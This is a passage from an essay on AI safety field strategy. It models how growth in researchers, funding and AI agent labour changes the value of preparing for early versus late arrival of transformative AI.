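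The field's growth rate is uncertain. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years is 40% a year, but this overstates growth because part of the rise comes from adding organisations that the 2022 list had missed. Curves fitted to the 2025 data give 21% a year for technical staff and roughly 30% for non-technical staff. These understate growth because they assume that every organisation has had its 2025 headcount since its founding, which inflates the early years. The non-technical curve is also a straight line, so its percentage growth would fall as the field gets bigger. A rate of 25% a year is a reasonable middle guess.

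Nobody appears to have repeated the count in 2026. Growth of 25% would bring the count to about 1,400, or 2,100 to 2,800 if the reader was right about the undercount. Training fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the 2025 total, though many won't find jobs in the field.

Funding for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people working on it. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Many of these grants will pay for several years of work. The research group Epoch AI will get $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two. If AI arrives at the end of 2027, some of this money will be spent too late to help.

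Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years. When money triples and the number of people rises by only a quarter, an extra skilled person becomes more valuable relative to an extra dollar. This supports Forethought's advice that experienced people should lean towards early arrival and funders towards later arrival.

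### What growth does to the value of early work

A field of 1,100 people that grows 25% a year does 2,475 person-years of work in two years and about 36,600 in ten, nearly fifteen times as much. Without growth, the ratio would be five. Undercounting the field by the same proportion every year doesn't affect the ratio.

Suppose AI will arrive in either two years or ten, preparing for the two dates is equally tractable, and each year's work is split equally between them. The table shows how many times more leverage the next person-year has if it goes to the earlier date rather than the later one.

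| Growth of the field | Person-years in two years | Person-years in ten | Leverage ratio, logarithmic returns | Leverage ratio, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | 11,000 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 10% a year | 2,310 | 17,500 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| 25% a year | 2,475 | 36,600 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 40% a year | 2,640 | 76,800 | 29 | 7.6 |
| 25% a year, with past work | 6,875 | 41,000 | 6 | 2.9 |

The last row adds 4,400 person-years of past work, which is what the field would have done by now if it had always grown at 25%. If all of that work is still useful at both dates, more than half of the advantage disappears, because early arrival is less neglected than it appears when only future work is counted.

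Crowding also reduces the advantage under logarithmic returns. With a yearly exponent of 0.3, larger teams add little research, so ten years of growth produce about 6.7 times as much research as two years do, and the advantage falls to that figure.

The problem may also grow. A reader of the 2025 count estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was rising by 30–40% a year, faster than the number of technical safety researchers. If what matters is the ratio of safety work to capabilities work, and capabilities work grows 35% a year, then ten years of safety effort add up to only 3.8 times as much as two years.

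Growth strengthens the argument that people should prepare for early arrival now and leave late arrival to their successors. With logarithmic returns and no transfer, everyone now in the field should prepare for the earlier date if it deserves a larger share of the ten years' work than the share done in the first two years. The first two years account for 20% of the work in a field that stays the same size and 7% in one that grows 25% a year. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 estimate that later arrival would receive ten times as much work also supports preparing for early arrival now.

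But the successors appear only if somebody recruits and trains them. Suppose recruitment work could raise the growth rate from 25% to 26% for ten years. The field would gain about 1,900 person-years, but only 11 of them in the first two years. With equal weights on the two dates, that gain is as valuable as about sixty people working full-time for the first two years, or more than 5% of the field. So growth also strengthens the case for some work that takes years to help, if that work makes the field grow. It does little to strengthen the case for slow research that a bigger field could do later.

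Some reasons for putting no effort into one world get weaker as the field grows. In the earlier two-world example with S-shaped returns, it was best to concentrate on one world below 100 units of effort and to split evenly above that. A field with 60 units that grew 25% a year would pass 100 in a little over two years. In the example where the first person-year has a limited value, a field of 40 person-years should give the late world nothing, but a field of 100 should give it 8. Advice to concentrate that was right for a few dozen researchers in 2015 could therefore be wrong for thousands, even if no forecast had changed.

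### AI systems as a source of effort

AI systems now do some of the work that people used to do, so a headcount understates the field's effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, speed up the company's own research. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

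These percentages don't translate directly into extra workers. If agents did 46% of a researcher's work and checking it took no time, the researcher could do at most 1.85 times as much as before. At 23%, the limit was 1.3 times. Real gains are smaller because someone has to set the tasks and find the failures.

AI labour can also turn money into effort quickly. A funder can't train an experienced researcher by the end of 2027, but can pay for computing now, and Coefficient Giving is encouraging grantees to ask for more of it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up $23,000 a day in agent costs, which would be almost $6 million over 250 working days. So extra money should be easier to spend on early arrival than it was when it could only pay salaries.

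If AI labour adds the same percentage to human work every year, the ratio between the ten-year and two-year totals stays at fifteen, and the best split doesn't change. The split changes if the percentage varies from year to year. The table compares two extreme cases of this with a field that has only human workers. The last column shows how large a share of the weights arrival in two years must have before everyone now in the field should prepare for it.

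| AI labour | Person-years if AI arrives in two years | If AI arrives in ten | Ratio | Early share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,475 | 36,600 | 15 | 7% |
| Equal to the 1,100 people in the first year, then doubling every year | 5,775 | 1.16 million | 201 | 0.5% |
| 50,000 person-years, all in the last year before arrival | 52,475 | 86,600 | 1.6 | 38% |

If AI labour builds up steadily, early arrival becomes even more neglected relative to late arrival. But if AI labour kept doubling, transformative AI would probably arrive in less than ten years, so the scenarios where it takes ten years are mostly ones where progress slowed down.

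The last row assumes a surge shortly before arrival, whether arrival is early or late. This is plausible because an AI that can take over from humanity will probably come soon after AIs that can do most research. The two totals are then nearly equal, so the neglect of early arrival matters much less. If the earlier date has less than about 37% of the weight, all present human work should go to the later one. In a field without AI labour, a weight of 7% was enough to put all the work on the earlier date. The whole human field is now in the newcomer's position, a small actor beside a much larger effort, so it should put nearly everything on one date.

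The 50,000 figure is invented, and crowding would reduce the effect of such a surge. With a yearly exponent of 0.3, adding 50,000 person-years of AI labour to the second year would only about double the research done before early arrival. Safety researchers might not have access to the best systems either, as Cook and Corlouer assumed.

If a surge is likely, people can do a lot of good by making AI labour more useful for safety. They could develop ways to check research that AI systems produce, or get companies to promise computing power for it in advance. Raising the value of 50,000 person-years of AI labour by 1% is worth 500 person-years, a fifth of what the human field would do in two years. The surge would come whenever AI arrives, so this work helps whether AI arrives early or late, provided that the checks still work on later systems and the companies that made the promises still lead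 AI development.
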